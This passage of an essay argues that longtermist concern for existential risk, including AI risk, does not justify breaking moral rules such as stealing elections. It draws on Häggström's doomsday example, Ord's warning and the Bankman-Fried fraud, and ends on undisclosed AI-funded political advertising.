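The mathematician Olle Häggström gave an example in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). Intelligence officers tell the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of success. If $10^{16}$ future lives are at stake, that chance amounts to an expected loss of ten billion people, while Germany has fewer than 90 million. By this arithmetic, the president should destroy the whole country with nuclear weapons. Häggström takes existential risk very seriously, but he regards this result as a reason to distrust the arithmetic.

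Most longtermists reject such conclusions too. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act, people feel justified in doing whatever it takes. He says they must never give in to this, because one person without integrity can damage the whole cause. Bankman-Fried, who had paid for Flynn's campaign, was convicted in 2023 of stealing billions of dollars from his customers. Effective altruists who had no part in the theft lost money and public trust because of it.

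A critic can answer that good intentions are not a safeguard, and that a theory that places so much value on the future will keep tempting people to make exceptions. But the case for keeping the rules rests on the effects of cheating as well as on good character. Suppose two camps each believe the other's candidate would bring catastrophe closer, as many people did in 2016 and 2024, and decide that this justifies cheating. They cannot both be right, and if they cheat equally well, their efforts cancel and the country is left with elections that nobody trusts.

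Cheating by one side alone is hardly better. In the first invented case, the preferred candidate's victory cut existential risk by 0.15 percentage points. Stealing the election could cancel that gain by raising the risk of dictatorship or civil conflict only slightly. People who fear that AI could keep one ruler in power permanently have a special reason to protect the courts, elections and habit of obeying the law that would constrain such a ruler.

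Some philosophers hold that moral rules can give way when breaking one is the only way to prevent a certain disaster. An election almost never meets that condition, because the disaster is uncertain, the candidate's effect on it is even less certain, and lawful options remain. Even in a real emergency, a rule that slows people down can save them, as the need for Arkhipov's consent did in 1962.

Ordinary campaigning can also breach these limits. News From The States describes an AI-funded group whose advertisements attacked immigration enforcement in North Carolina and demanded in Texas that officials "seal the border". Such advertising is legal, but voters who saw it had no way of knowing that the sponsors' real interest was AI. A campaign that says the future of humanity depends on good judgement about AI should at least tell voters that it is about AI.
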